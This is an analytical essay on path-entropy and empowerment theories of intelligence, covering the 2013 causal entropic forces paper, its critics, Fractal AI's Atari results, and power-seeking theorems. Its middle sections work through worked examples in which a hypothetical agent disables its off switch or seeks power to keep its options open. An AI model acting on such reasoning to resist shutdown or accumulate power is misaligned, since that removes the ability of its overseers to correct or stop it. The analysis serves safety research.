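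Mylonas and Moreno-Bote agree that the constraint is explicit in active inference and implicit in their own principle, and say that both theories combine a pressure to explore with a pressure to stay viable. They don't answer the claim that real death has high entropy. Moreno-Bote and colleagues treat terminal states as limits that the body sets on behaviour, separate from what drives behaviour. They suggest that thirst and pain evolved as warnings that such a state is near.

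That is a reasonable defence of the theory as a model of animals, whose bodies do fail. Empowerment also needs someone to specify an agent and its actions. But having to specify what counts as death weakens the theory's claim to do without designed goals. The quadruped can apply the same forces with its legs whether it is standing or lying on its back, so with β = 0 it would have no reason to stay upright if the experimenters hadn't counted a fall as death.

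## Is maximizing future options a theory of intelligence?

Wissner-Gross also promoted causal entropic forces as needing no designed goals. He told Inside Science, for *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), that his software "self-determines what its own objective is", and that essentially all other AI needs someone to specify a goal. He and Freer had not made this claim in their paper. The claims in the paper, the public statements and the advertising for the software differ greatly in strength, and much of the dispute about the theory comes from confusing them.

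### Three versions of the claim

In the paper, Wissner-Gross and Freer cautiously say that their force could become the starting point for a "potentially universal" account of adaptive behaviour. They also suggest, in about a sentence each and without calculations, that their results could lead to a physical definition of wealth, a generalization of the theory that gravity is an entropic force, and measures of how adaptive anything is, from a biological molecule to a planet's ecosystems. Their earlier conference abstract, *A Thermodynamic Model for Behavioral Intelligence*, had already described the theory as a simple but general model of intelligence.

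Wissner-Gross went further in public than in the paper, where maximizing path entropy produces some behaviour that looks intelligent. "We basically view this as a grand unified theory of intelligence," he told Inside Science. In November 2013 he gave a TEDx talk, *A new equation for intelligence*, on the formula F = T∇S_τ. According to a transcript, *An Equation for Intelligence*, he called the formula probably the closest equivalent to an E = mc² for intelligence that he had seen. He also defined intelligence as a force that acts to maximize future freedom of action.

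The boldest claims concern Entropica, the software that ran the simulations. The narrator of a video in the talk says that Entropica passed several animal intelligence tests, played human games and earned money trading stocks, all without being told to. The animal tests are the two puzzles in the paper, but the paper's main text doesn't include any games or trading. Wissner-Gross also told io9 about an early experiment with a pogo stick, in which Entropica found a pattern of pushes that broke the simulation. Neither the video nor the interview includes figures for judging how well Entropica traded or played.

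Entropica's designers gave every system the same goal, higher path entropy, and the cart balanced its pole because doing so raised path entropy. The claim that Entropica had no goal is true only in the sense that they didn't write a separate goal for each task. Klyubin and colleagues had already avoided that with their empowerment controller, which kept a pole upright in 2008. In the LessWrong discussion *[LINK] Causal Entropic Forces*, a commenter who worked with Polani's circle welcomed Entropica's two designers as "former outsiders" but complained that they had overlooked a lot of earlier work.

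### Marcus and Davis, and Ball's reply

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized the work in *The New Yorker* in May 2013. They cited an account by the science writer Philip Ball (2013) as an example of media hype, and Ball replied on his blog in *Entropy strikes at the New Yorker* (2013).

Marcus and Davis, as Ball quotes them, called the physics "make-believe" because real particles don't gather in the middle of a box. They saw no evidence that causal entropic processes affect neurons or muscles. They described the results as a handful of toy problems, and saw no reason to take the theory seriously as a contribution to AI until it could compete with the best existing programs. They also objected that intelligent beings often give up options. An ape that can have a grape or a cucumber takes the grape instead of waiting forever to keep both options open,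 and people who marry deliberately restrict their choices.

Ball thought they had misread the paper. He had written in his account that the researchers "just imposed" the force on their particles, and he saw nothing wrong with that. Physicists often build intuition with toy models, asking what would follow if a system obeyed some invented rule. He found it interesting that such an abstract rule could produce such striking behaviour. He also found no promise in the paper to outperform existing AI.

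A week later Ball had watched the Entropica video and partly changed his mind. In *Stuck in the middle again* (2013) he still called the paper sober but found the video "rather over the top". He asked whether Entropica had made real money or had only done reasonably well in a simple simulated market. He also quoted Wissner-Gross's hypothesis that causal entropic forces provide a new "biophysical model for explaining sophisticated intelligent behavior" in humans and other animals. Ball thought this might mean only that the model produces behaviour that looks similar. But if Wissner-Gross meant to explain what animals do, Ball thought Marcus and Davis were right to ask about neurons and muscles.

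Davis told Ball that they disagreed partly because they came from different disciplines. A physicist may admire a short equation that produces something like elementary intelligence. Davis, who works on AI, wanted explanatory or computational power and cared very little about brevity, since useful psychological theories and AI programs are rarely short.

Ball's defence justifies the paper, at least as an exploration of an invented rule, though Kappen's objection leaves it unclear which rule the simulations followed. It doesn't justify a "grand unified theory", which has to explain intelligence as it actually occurs.

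Other scientists were more welcoming but reserved judgement. Simon DeDeo of the Santa Fe Institute called the paper provocative and "not science as usual", and considered it an honest attempt at very big questions. He suggested examining whether Wikipedia, treated as a system, behaves as the paper describes. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who evolves simulated robots, wanted to understand how the method achieved its results. He had some reservations but thought they might come from differences in jargon.

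### Giving up options on purpose

Giving up some options can open up others, which weakens the example of marriage. Suppose a student can keep doing odd jobs, with three choices a year, or enter a two-year apprenticeship that offers no choices but leads to a trade with ten choices a year.

| Horizon | Possible paths with odd jobs | Possible paths with the apprenticeship |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 9 | 1 |
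| 3 years | 27 | 10 |
| 4 years | 81 | 100 |
| 5 years | 243 | 1,000 |

A student who maximizes the number of paths over three years turns the apprenticeship down, but one who looks four years ahead accepts it. Many promises work the same way. Someone who promises to repay a loan gives up some future freedom but can now do things they couldn't do without the money.

This reply fails once the borrower has benefited from the commitment. After the money is spent, repaying it only reduces what the borrower can do next. A borrower who maximized options would default unless the lender could take away more options than repayment would. People do sometimes default, but it isn't stupid to repay a debt that nobody could enforce. Finishing a task can raise the same difficulty, because a builder who turns a pile of bricks into one house gives up the other houses it could have become.

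Apes prefer grapes to cucumbers, and this is harder to explain in terms of future options than marriage is. Under the 2013 rule, the particle in a box moves to the centre and stays near it, so it keeps its options but makes little use of them. An agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle does use its options, because its only aim is varied behaviour. But if a grape and a cucumber lead to equally varied futures, the agent will choose them equally often.

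Ball answered that Wissner-Gross and Freer never claimed that all intelligent behaviour follows their rule. He argued that a bacterium swimming toward a chemical may show rudimentary cognition, even though people sometimes decide not to approach a smell they like. This is a fair reading of the paper, but it doesn't work as a defence of the definition in the talk, under which taking the grape would have to be either unintelligent or a way of keeping options open.

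### Futures that are equally open

Entropy depends only on the probabilities of outcomes. Swapping the probabilities of a good outcome and a bad one therefore leaves path entropy unchanged. A driver who only maximizes path entropy and must choose between two roads with equal path entropy has no reason to take the one where an injured stranger needs help.

Wissner-Gross's favourite example, Go programs, includes a preference for winning. In the talk, he said that the best Go programs try to maximize future options. He was more precise with io9, saying that they choose the move that preserves the greatest fraction of possible *wins*. Suppose one move leaves 100 continuations, of which 20 are wins, and another leaves 50, of which 30 are wins. The first leaves more options, but the program chooses the second because 60% of its continuations are wins, compared with 20% for the first. Counting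 continuations isn't enough to pick a winning move, because the count is the same whichever player the program is supposed to help.

The best reply is that options are useful to an agent that doesn't yet know what it will want. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) takes this view of Wissner-Gross and Freer's theory, suggesting that an AI system can get better at maximizing utility by maximizing its future options. A simple model shows how much they are worth. Suppose that each available outcome will turn out to have a value anywhere between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely and independent of each other. The agent will learn these values before it chooses. With n outcomes to choose from, the expected value of the best one is

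n/(n + 1).

With one outcome available, an agent gets 0.5 on average. The best of four is worth 0.8 on average, and the best of nine is worth 0.9. More options are always better, but each adds less than the one before. An agent that already knows of an outcome worth 0.95 should take it, even if that means giving up nine outcomes whose values it doesn't know. The ape should do the same, since it knows that it likes grapes. Someone whose tastes keep changing has more reason to keep alternatives open.

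This argument supports empowerment better than path entropy. In the two-room example, path entropy is higher in the room with eight random exits than in the one with four doors that the agent can choose between. But an agent that can't choose its exit can expect only 0.5 however many exits there are, while one that can choose between four doors can expect 0.8. Both measures also fail to account for how similar the options are. Having ten nearly identical jobs to choose from is worth little more than having one. To know which differences matter, an agent needs some idea of what it might come to want.

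A thought experiment in Wissner-Gross's talk illustrates the difference between means and ends. Aliens watch the Earth for billions of years and see asteroids strike it regularly. Around the year 2000, the asteroids that would have hit it start to veer away or explode. He argues that explaining this is the same as understanding the physical nature of intelligence. Deflecting an asteroid keeps many futures open, but people who wanted only to raise their children or go on playing chess would deflect it too. The aliens could therefore conclude that something on Earth was protecting its future, but not that it ultimately wanted an open future.

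### Knowing what will happen

An agent can't compare its possible futures unless it can predict them. The program in the 2013 simulations already had the equations of motion, so it didn't need to learn how a pole swings or that walls are solid. Children and animals have to learn such things, and that learning is a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

Wissner-Gross and Freer partly anticipated this when they suggested that agents might sample futures from learned models. They also say that agents could differ in adaptiveness, with the causal path temperature T_c as the agent's strength and the horizon τ as its ability to anticipate the future. But neither T_c nor τ measures how accurately an agent predicts. Two agents can both look ten seconds ahead when one predicts the pole's motion accurately and the other is guessing, and the one that is guessing may push its cart the wrong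 way however strong it is.

A defender could point out that theories based on reward have the same gap. A thirsty animal has to learn where the water is, but this doesn't refute the idea that it wants to drink. This is a good defence, but it turns the theory into one about motivation. Intelligent agents would want to keep their options open, and their skill in doing so would still need an explanation.

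### Scoring success over many goals

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter put that skill at the centre of their definition of intelligence. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester quote it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In 2007 Legg and Hutter expressed it as a formula for the universal intelligence of a policy π:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^{−K(μ)} V(π,μ).

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate, each with its own rewards. V(π,μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments get more weight, and one that takes ten more bits to describe gets 1/1,024 of the weight.

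An agent that learns from reward soon does well both in an environment that rewards choosing grapes and in an equally simple one that rewards choosing cucumbers. An agent that ignores reward and chooses evenly between the two foods gets half of the available reward in each. It would do much better in environments where dying ends the rewards, because keeping its options open would also keep it alive.

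A serious practical drawback of the formula is that no program can calculate K(μ) for every environment. The formula also measures only an agent's results, while F = T∇S_τ specifies only how a system moves, so the two are not direct rivals. By Legg and Hutter's standard, the claim in the talk becomes the hypothesis that agents which maximize their future options do well across many environments with different goals. The four simulations of 2013 hardly test this, because the researchers didn't vary the goals or score the results against them.

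### Fractal AI

Marcus and Davis wanted evidence that the theory could compete with the best AI programs. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester came closest to providing such evidence with Fractal Monte Carlo, their planning method inspired by the 2013 paper.

The method starts with many "walkers", which are copies of the game in its present state, and gives each a random first action. At every step, the program calculates a score for each walker:

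virtual reward = R^α × D.

R is the walker's reward and D is its distance from another walker picked at random, both rescaled to be comparable. The program then compares each walker with a second random one. If the first has the lower score, it may jump to the other's state and copy its first action. The probability of a jump is the difference between the two scores divided by the lower score, so a walker that scores 2 would jump to one that scores 3 half of the time. Walkers that don't jump make another random move. At the horizon, the program picks its real action according to how many walkers have each first action.

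The distance term spreads the walkers out, while the reward term gathers them where the score is high. With α = 0, only the distance term matters. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester describe this setting as a goal-less "common sense" that can keep a plane flying almost indefinitely, and call it nearly equivalent to maximizing empowerment. This overstates the similarity, because random events can also drive walkers apart, and empowerment would discount the variety that results.

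They tested the method on 50 Atari video games and reported these results:

| Compared with | Games won, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| A professional game tester after two hours of training | 49 |
| The human world record | 32 |
| The best earlier planning programs | 50 |
| The best learning programs | 45 |

The count of 50 wins over planning programs is slightly exaggerated. Their own list of scores shows 45 clear wins and four ties. In the remaining game, *Wizard of Wor*, an earlier program had scored 161,640 against their 99,900, though they say that the game's score stops at 99,999. Their method also used on average 359 times fewer simulated steps per action than the earlier planners, which needed at least 150,000. In a shorter paper, *Solving Atari Games Using Fractals And Entropy* (2018), they describe this as an improvement of several orders of magnitude.

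These are strong results for a planning method, but they don't answer the objections to the theory. The walkers were copies of the game, so the program had a perfect model and never had to learn one. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester call the comparison with learning programs "apples-to-bananas" for this reason. The preferences came from the game's own score, and their table of Atari results has no entry for the goal-less setting. When they wanted a simulated rocket to pick up rocks with a hook and deliver them, they had to add a reward for bringing the hook closer to its target. The results therefore show that a widely spread search is good at finding high scores, but they don't show that the spread alone produces intelligent behaviour.

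Learning programs have since caught up on Atari. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games of the usual set without searching ahead in a copy of the game. There appears to be no published test in which a method based on path entropy alone competes with the leading AI systems of 2026. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is the most widely used member of this family in practice, and it still relies on a reward. Research without external rewards still mostly uses small simulated worlds, such as the five-by-five grid Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used in 2026.

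## Would a path-entropy maximizer resist being switched off?

The absorbing states in these small simulated worlds usually stand for death, but permanent switch-off has the same mathematical form. Once the agent is off, every later step adds zero entropy. While it is running, any choice between two or more actions can add entropy. A far-sighted maximizer therefore ranks being off below running, even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues write that "our framework implicitly incorporates a survival instinct". They expect an agent to avoid even a room with many available actions if it also contains many absorbing states.

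According to a more familiar argument, known as instrumental convergence, agents with almost any goal will resist shutdown because they can't pursue the goal once they are off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Survival could help with one of them and conflict with the rest. This objection has little force for a pure path-entropy maximizer, which has only one goal.

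### A way to rule out switch-off

Take an agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle and counts only action entropy (α = 1, β = 0). It has four ordinary actions at every step and a discount factor of 0.9. If nothing can ever stop it, it earns ln 4, or 1.39 nats, per step, and its future is worth

ln 4/(1 − 0.9) = 13.9 nats.

Now suppose that every step carries a 10% chance of permanent switch-off. Each further step then counts for only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 as much as the one before, and the value falls to

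ln 4/(1 − 0.81) = 7.3 nats.

Finally, offer the agent, once only, a fifth action that rules out switch-off from then on. The future after the fifth action is worth 0.9 × 13.86, or 12.48 nats, while the future after an ordinary action is worth 0.81 × 7.30, or 5.91. Under the softmax policy, the agent takes the fifth action with probability

e^{12.48}/(e^{12.48} + 4e^{5.91}) = 99.4%.

The result depends heavily on how much weight the agent gives to the future:

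| Discount factor | Value with no risk of switch-off | Value with a 10% risk per step | Probability of taking the fifth action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 nats | 1.39 nats | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2.77 nats | 2.52 nats | 24% |
| 0.8 | 6.93 nats | 4.95 nats | 64% |
| 0.9 | 13.86 nats | 7.30 nats | 99.4% |

With a discount factor of zero, the agent ignores everything after the present choice, so it values all five actions equally and takes the fifth with probability 1/5.

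The agent would also give up some of its options for safety. Even if the fifth action permanently removed one of its four ordinary actions, the agent would take it 93% of the time at a discount factor of 0.9. If the offer stays open, this falls to about 66% at each step, because the agent can accept later. It then has a 5% chance of being switched off before it accepts.

### Where the argument breaks down

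An agent that measures path entropy over the next five steps acts the same whether or not it will be switched off at the tenth, because that shutdown is beyond its horizon. With discounting, the effect of a shutdown instead shrinks gradually the further away it is. Suppose the agent faces no random risk but will definitely be switched off after a fixed number of steps unless it takes the fifth action now. At a discount factor of 0.9, it takes that action 97% of the time if ten steps remain, 57% if twenty and 21% if fifty. But a horizon moves forward with the agent, so a distant shutdown eventually falls within it, and the agent may or may not still have time to prevent it.

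The agent also has less reason to avoid a switch-off that someone can reverse. If it always restarts after one step off, it takes the fifth action 44% of the time, because it loses only some time. If the designers also stop the clock while it is off, so that it resumes with the same future and no extra discounting, it loses nothing and takes the fifth action only 20% of the time. An agent could even prefer to be shut down if it expected to restart one step later with eight actions and no further risk. Being off would then be worth 18.7 nats, more than running forever with four actions.

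In all these cases the off state is worth zero because the modeller chose that value. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set the value of every state without energy to zero as a boundary condition. Suppose the model instead gives a switched-off agent four actions that do nothing. Action entropy doesn't depend on whether actions have effects, so being off is now worth 13.9 nats, the same as being on, and the agent is indifferent. With five such actions, being off would be worth 16.1 nats and the agent would prefer it. Measuring entropy relative to a default policy that is uniform over the available actions also makes the agent indifferent, since every state is then worth zero.

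For continuous actions, the choice of units can reverse an agent's preference about being switched off. A motor torque chosen uniformly between −1 and +1 newton-metres has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. In units of ten newton-metres, the same range is 0.2 wide, so the entropy is ln 0.2, or −1.61 nats. If a program adds up these entropies and scores the off state as zero, the agent avoids switch-off in the first case and seeks it in the second, though the motor is the same. The inconsistency comes from scoring the off state as zero, because a torque fixed at exactly one value has an entropy of minus infinity.

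### When the rest of the world counts

If β is above zero, the agent also values randomness that it doesn't control, and the world may contain more of that without the agent. Kiefer's point about the high entropy of real death is one example, and an experiment by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues suggests another. An agent shares a five-by-five arena with a pet that moves at random. The agent can use a lever in a corner to open or close a fence that, when closed, confines the pet to one side. With β = 0, the fence is open about half of the time. With β = 1, the agent leaves it open nearly all the time, giving up some of its freedom to use the lever so that the pet can roam. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism.

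Nothing in that arena can switch the agent off, but suppose the fence opened only while the agent was off. A pet beside the fence has six possible moves when it is closed and nine when it is open, so opening it adds ln(9/6), or 0.41 nats, per step. By being off, the agent would lose the ln 9, or 2.20 nats, per step that comes from its own nine actions. It would therefore stay on if only one pet were beside the fence, but with six pets the gain would be 2.43 nats per step, so it would do better to be off.

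An entropy maximizer can also prefer some endings to others. In an example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), an agent has two actions, and both lead to absorbing states. One always leads to the same state, and the other leads to either of two states with equal probability. With equal weights on action and transition entropy, the agent chooses the random ending two times out of three. But it gains the extra ln 2 nats only once, so an agent that could keep running would rarely choose that ending instead.

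Under Wissner-Gross and Freer's 2013 definition, the argument for resistance can fail even without livelier surroundings. Cutting the power to a cart leaves the heat reservoir in place, so the cart and pole still jiggle and still have many possible paths. The hypothetical futures leave out the causal entropic force, so they already describe an undriven cart. Turning off the force wouldn't change them, so the force wouldn't steer the cart away from being switched off. It would do so only if switch-off also restricted the cart's movement, for example by locking its wheels. An occupancy agent, by contrast, includes its own future choices in the calculation, and it would lose those choices if switched off.

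### Empowerment and Ringstrom's agent

An empowerment maximizer counts only what its own actions can bring about. Once switched off, it has zero empowerment, even if its parts still jiggle and pets still roam around it.

The same example works for empowerment if each action leads to a distinct outcome. One-step empowerment is 2 bits with four reliable actions. If the agent has a 10% chance of being switched off whatever it does, the outcome depends on its action only 90% of the time, and empowerment falls to 1.8 bits. The fifth action leads to a state with 2 bits, while an ordinary action leads to an expected 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 bits, so a greedy agent always takes the fifth action.

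Greedy agents with short horizons ignore later dangers, but empowerment also has a far-sighted version. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, add up discounted one-step information over the whole future. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) gives their equation, which without external reward becomes

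V(s) = max E[log(q(a|s′,s)/π(a|s)) + γV(s′)].

Here q is the probability of the action inferred from its result, and the maximum is over both q and the policy π. If the result reveals the action, the logarithm is positive. A switched-off agent has only one action, so there is nothing to infer and each step contributes zero. Leibfried and colleagues prove that the optimal values exist and are unique, even without a reward. In the example, running safely is again worth 13.9 nats, running at risk is worth 6.6, and the agent takes the fifth action 99.7% of the time.

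*Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) comes closest to building such an agent. Its Self-Preserving Agent has internal, physiological states as well as a position in the world, and it can get stuck in an absorbing state if it fails to plan and carry out the right tasks. The agent uses a new class of Bellman equations to predict where and when each plan will end and how it will change those internal states. It then calculates how much each plan would change its empowerment, a difference Ringstrom calls valence, and chooses the sequence of goals with the largest gain. The agent seeks freedom and avoids internal "death-states" without any reward signal.

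Ringstrom's later framework, *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), uses the same subtraction to value objects. It compares an agent's empowerment at every position in a grid with and without a key, and the difference is the key's value at that position. A key can be valuable because it gives the agent access to more of the world or because it helps the agent sustain itself. By this standard, a device that blocked the off switch in the example would be worth 0.2 bits of one-step empowerment, the difference between 2 and 1.8.

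Ringstrom presents the agent as a proof of principle, and it shows that self-preservation can come from empowerment without a reward for staying alive. But someone had to design the physiology and decide which internal states are absorbing. The agent also guards against its own bodily failure, and nobody in the model decides to switch it off.

### A switch with an operator

There appears to be no published experiment in which a path-entropy or empowerment maximizer faces a person who can switch it off. Agents in these simulations die from hunger, from falls or when a cat catches them, and the 10% risk in the example above is the same whatever the agent does. But human operators usually have reasons for pressing a switch, and an agent that can predict those reasons may do better by cooperating.

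Suppose an operator forbids one of the four ordinary actions, and the agent has a 10% chance of being switched off each time it takes that action, but not otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent takes the forbidden action about 10% of the time instead of 25%. If it is then given one chance to use the fifth action, which disables the switch, it does so about 60% of the time, compared with 99.4% when the risk was unavoidable. The same objective leads the agent both to follow the rule more often and to disable the switch, and how often it does each depends on the rule the operator sets.

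*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a human who can press a robot's off switch and a robot that can disable the switch first. A robot that takes its objective for granted has an incentive to disable the switch, unless the human is perfectly rational. This incentive doesn't require a survival instinct, because the robot can't achieve its objective if it is switched off. To have an incentive to keep the switch working, the robot must be uncertain about what is worth achieving and treat the human's decision as evidence about it.

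A path-entropy maximizer has no such uncertainty about its objective, so it learns nothing about that objective from an operator who switches it off for annoying the neighbours. It could still learn from an operator who sees dangers that it has missed. Suppose the operator pauses the agent for one step whenever its next move would destroy it, and the agent faces no further risk after the pause. The pause leaves it with 12.5 of its 13.9 nats and the accident would leave it with none, so it has good reason to protect that operator's switch. But it would want to keep the switch only as long as it expected the operator to use it in ways that preserve its future entropy.

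A path-entropy maximizer's formula specifies its motive, but its behaviour toward an operator remains untested. Researchers who test language models, which are not path-entropy maximizers, have the opposite problem. They can observe behaviour, but *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cautions that choosing to keep running in a test doesn't demonstrate a motive of self-preservation. Even if a path-entropy maximizer did resist, it would take a further argument to get from shutdown avoidance to the disempowerment of humanity, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out.

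### Could such an agent accept switch-off?

The easiest change is to make the agent indifferent, for instance by adding dummy actions to the off state or leaving the switch out of the agent's predictions. An indifferent agent has no motive to disable its switch or to look after it. In the example, it would still take the fifth action one time in five, because the action is available. Leaving the switch out of the predictions may also be difficult if the agent learns from experience. *The Law of Stop* (2026), on the governance of AI agents, cites work showing that reinforcement learners can learn from repeated interruptions either to avoid them or to seek them. Only some learning algorithms can be made safe in this respect.

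Designers could instead penalize interference with the switch. To bring the probability of the fifth action below one in a million, they would need a penalty of about 19 nats at a discount factor of 0.9, and about 138 at 0.99. A penalty that works for one agent could therefore be far too small for one that looks further ahead. Under a softmax policy, no finite penalty would bring the probability to zero.

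Benavoli and colleagues prove a related result for ordinary utility scales: to make disobeying a shutdown command never permissible, the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for a task. They propose giving the command strict priority over everything else. An entropy maximizer designed this way would first discard any action that disobeys the command, then maximize entropy over the remaining actions. This would rule out the fifth action if the designers recognized it as disobedience. *The Law of Stop*, which also describes this work, adds that the solution works only if the surrounding infrastructure can cope with the agent's transition to a safe state.

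Another proposal, from *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026), is to give an AI system the primary goal of shutting itself down and, if it can't, the secondary goal of being helpful. The system would run inside a deliberately weak enclosure, with an off switch just outside. If it became nearly capable enough to be dangerous, it should be able to break out, and it would then switch itself off.

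Five dummy actions in the off state would have a similar effect on an occupancy agent, since being off would then be worth 16.1 nats and running only 13.9. But the designers would then have given the agent a goal, which the theory was meant to make unnecessary. Conitzer also warns that an agent that prefers being off may still accumulate power while it can't reach the switch, possibly in order to reach it.

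## Would a path-entropy maximizer seek power over resources and other agents?

In 2013 Wissner-Gross told io9 that intelligence "may actually emerge from the effort of trying to take control of the world", by which he meant control of all possible futures. He suggested that most stories about dangerous AI may therefore have the order backwards, since in them people build a very intelligent machine, which then decides to take over the world. He added that AI systems may by nature resist any attempt to confine them.

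He had no general answer when asked how friendly such a system would be. He pointed to trading programs, which compete for scarce resources and, at high speeds, respond little to the human economy. But he didn't think competition was inevitable, because the disks in his cooperation puzzle had worked together when that made more futures possible.

These remarks were speculation, and the word "control" describes his formula poorly, because a causal entropic force favours varied futures whether or not anyone controls them. We need a separate measure of power to find out whether such a force leads to power.

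### Power as the ability to achieve many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They consider many possible reward functions and average how well an agent could do under each of them from a given state:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can expect from state s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer change it. The factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single step's reward. Suppose the reward of each state is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2. A state where it can stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average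 of the higher of two random rewards.

The main theorems concern what is best for most reward functions, and the proofs rely on symmetry. The fork from earlier, with one path on the left and three on the right, shows how this works. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be placed at the ends of the four paths in 24 ways. An agent that wants the highest reward turns left only in the 6 arrangements with the 4 on the left. Swapping that 4 with any of the three rewards on the right produces an arrangement in which the agent turns right. Each arrangement that favours left therefore corresponds to three that favour right, so turning right is best in 18 of the 24.

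The swap works for any set of rewards, so the theorems don't depend on a particular distribution. In general they guarantee only that the side with more options wins at least as many arrangements as it loses.

An agent that is permanently switched off usually stays in a single state, while one that stays on can settle in many. Turner and colleagues conclude that most reward functions favour staying on, at least for an agent that maximizes its average reward over the long run. In Pac-Man, for example, the player would avoid the ghosts under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's own score. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say they don't yet understand formally when seeking POWER disempowers other agents.

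The theorems assume an agent that acts optimally in a finite, fully observable world. They also require one set of futures to contain a copy of the other, which a difference in timing can prevent. Suppose the agent reaches the left-hand end of the fork one step sooner, γ is 0.5, and only the ends carry rewards, which are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Turning right is then optimal for only 37.5% of reward functions.

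Moving to the state with more POWER isn't always best for most reward functions. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, but the first action is best for only a third of reward functions. Most of what can be reached from the first state can also be reached from the second, so for most goals the first is a detour.

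Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* later extended the analysis to agents that learn from experience or choose at random. Turner has since said that he considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about AI alignment.

### Three quarters, twice

An agent that maximizes its own path entropy also turns right at the fork with probability 3/4. Path entropy is highest when the agent is equally likely to take each of the four paths, and three of them are on the right. The probability is the same for a reward maximizer whose rewards are independent and identically distributed, because each path is then equally likely to have the highest reward.

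But the figures describe different things. Among a thousand reward maximizers with random goals, about 750 turn right. Each goes where its reward is highest, regardless of how many options that leaves open. A single path-entropy maximizer turns right on about 750 of a thousand trips, with the same aim every time. Someone who saw only the turns couldn't tell the two cases apart.

After small changes to the fork, the path-entropy maximizer's chance of turning right no longer matches the share of reward functions that favour right. With γ = 0.5, it turns right 63% of the time, while 37.5% of reward functions favour right. If the three outcomes on the right are so alike that they always have the same reward, half of reward functions favour right, but an agent maximizing undiscounted path entropy still turns right three times out of four.

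A path-entropy maximizer pursues open options as its goal, while for most reward maximizers they are a means to something else. Some well-known objections to the theorems therefore don't apply to a path-entropy maximizer.

### What the critics dispute

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that we can learn little about how any actual agent will behave by counting reshuffled rewards. Someone who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her could have had the opposite values, and there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. But upbringing and moral learning made such harmful values unlikely. Thorstad thinks that training could do the same for AI systems. Turner and colleagues partly concede this. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that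 doesn't encourage bad forms of power-seeking.

This objection doesn't apply to a path-entropy maximizer, because its designers made keeping options open its goal. We can expect it to seek options without assuming that most goals would lead it to do so.

Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. The counting argument then implies that most reward functions would favour Dreamland over the outside world. A defender of the theorems could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much the same, but then counting states also proves little about whether an agent would avoid shutdown.

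A path-entropy maximizer has no such reason to stay out of Dreamland, because its formula ignores how similar states are. It would go wherever it had the most choices, so a big enough playground could keep it away from human affairs. It would still have a reason to protect the playground's power supply before going in.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that rationality alone biases the choices of an agent with random desires. Such an agent tends to preserve its desires and to leave less to chance. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes his finding of a further bias toward "choices which afford more choices later on", and reports his conclusion that the agent is no more likely than not to make choices that promote its own survival.

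Randomly chosen goals tend to favor actions with predictable outcomes, whereas maximizing path entropy can favor actions with random ones. Suppose an agent has three actions. Two each lead to a known outcome, and the third leads to either of two other outcomes with equal probability. If the outcomes have random, independent values between 0 and 1, the third action is best for only 29% of goals, because the average of two values is less likely to be extreme. An agent that follows the maximum occupancy principle, with equal weights on action and transition entropy, takes the third action half of the time if all the outcomes offer the same expected future entropy.

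In discussing how strongly AI systems would want power, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that a country can seek power without obliterating its competitors, partly because it may care a little about the people who live in them. A pure path-entropy maximizer doesn't care about anyone's welfare, so it lacks this reason for restraint. But Gallow argues, as Thorstad reports, that disempowering humans could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. This argument applies better to a path-entropy maximizer, because people add a great deal to the variety of possible futures.

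### Why no single scale of power works

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the claim that agents seek power. He represents a position as the set of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent could bring about from it. If one position's set contains all of another's and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first position. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose the first position, and will accept some sacrifice or risk to reach it.

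Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology. Tarsney admits that his results are elementary but thinks they are interesting because agents are willing to give something up for power. The more serious limitation is that one real position rarely includes all the options of another. Tarsney proves that when we know almost nothing about agents' goals, no complete ranking of positions can predict their choices.

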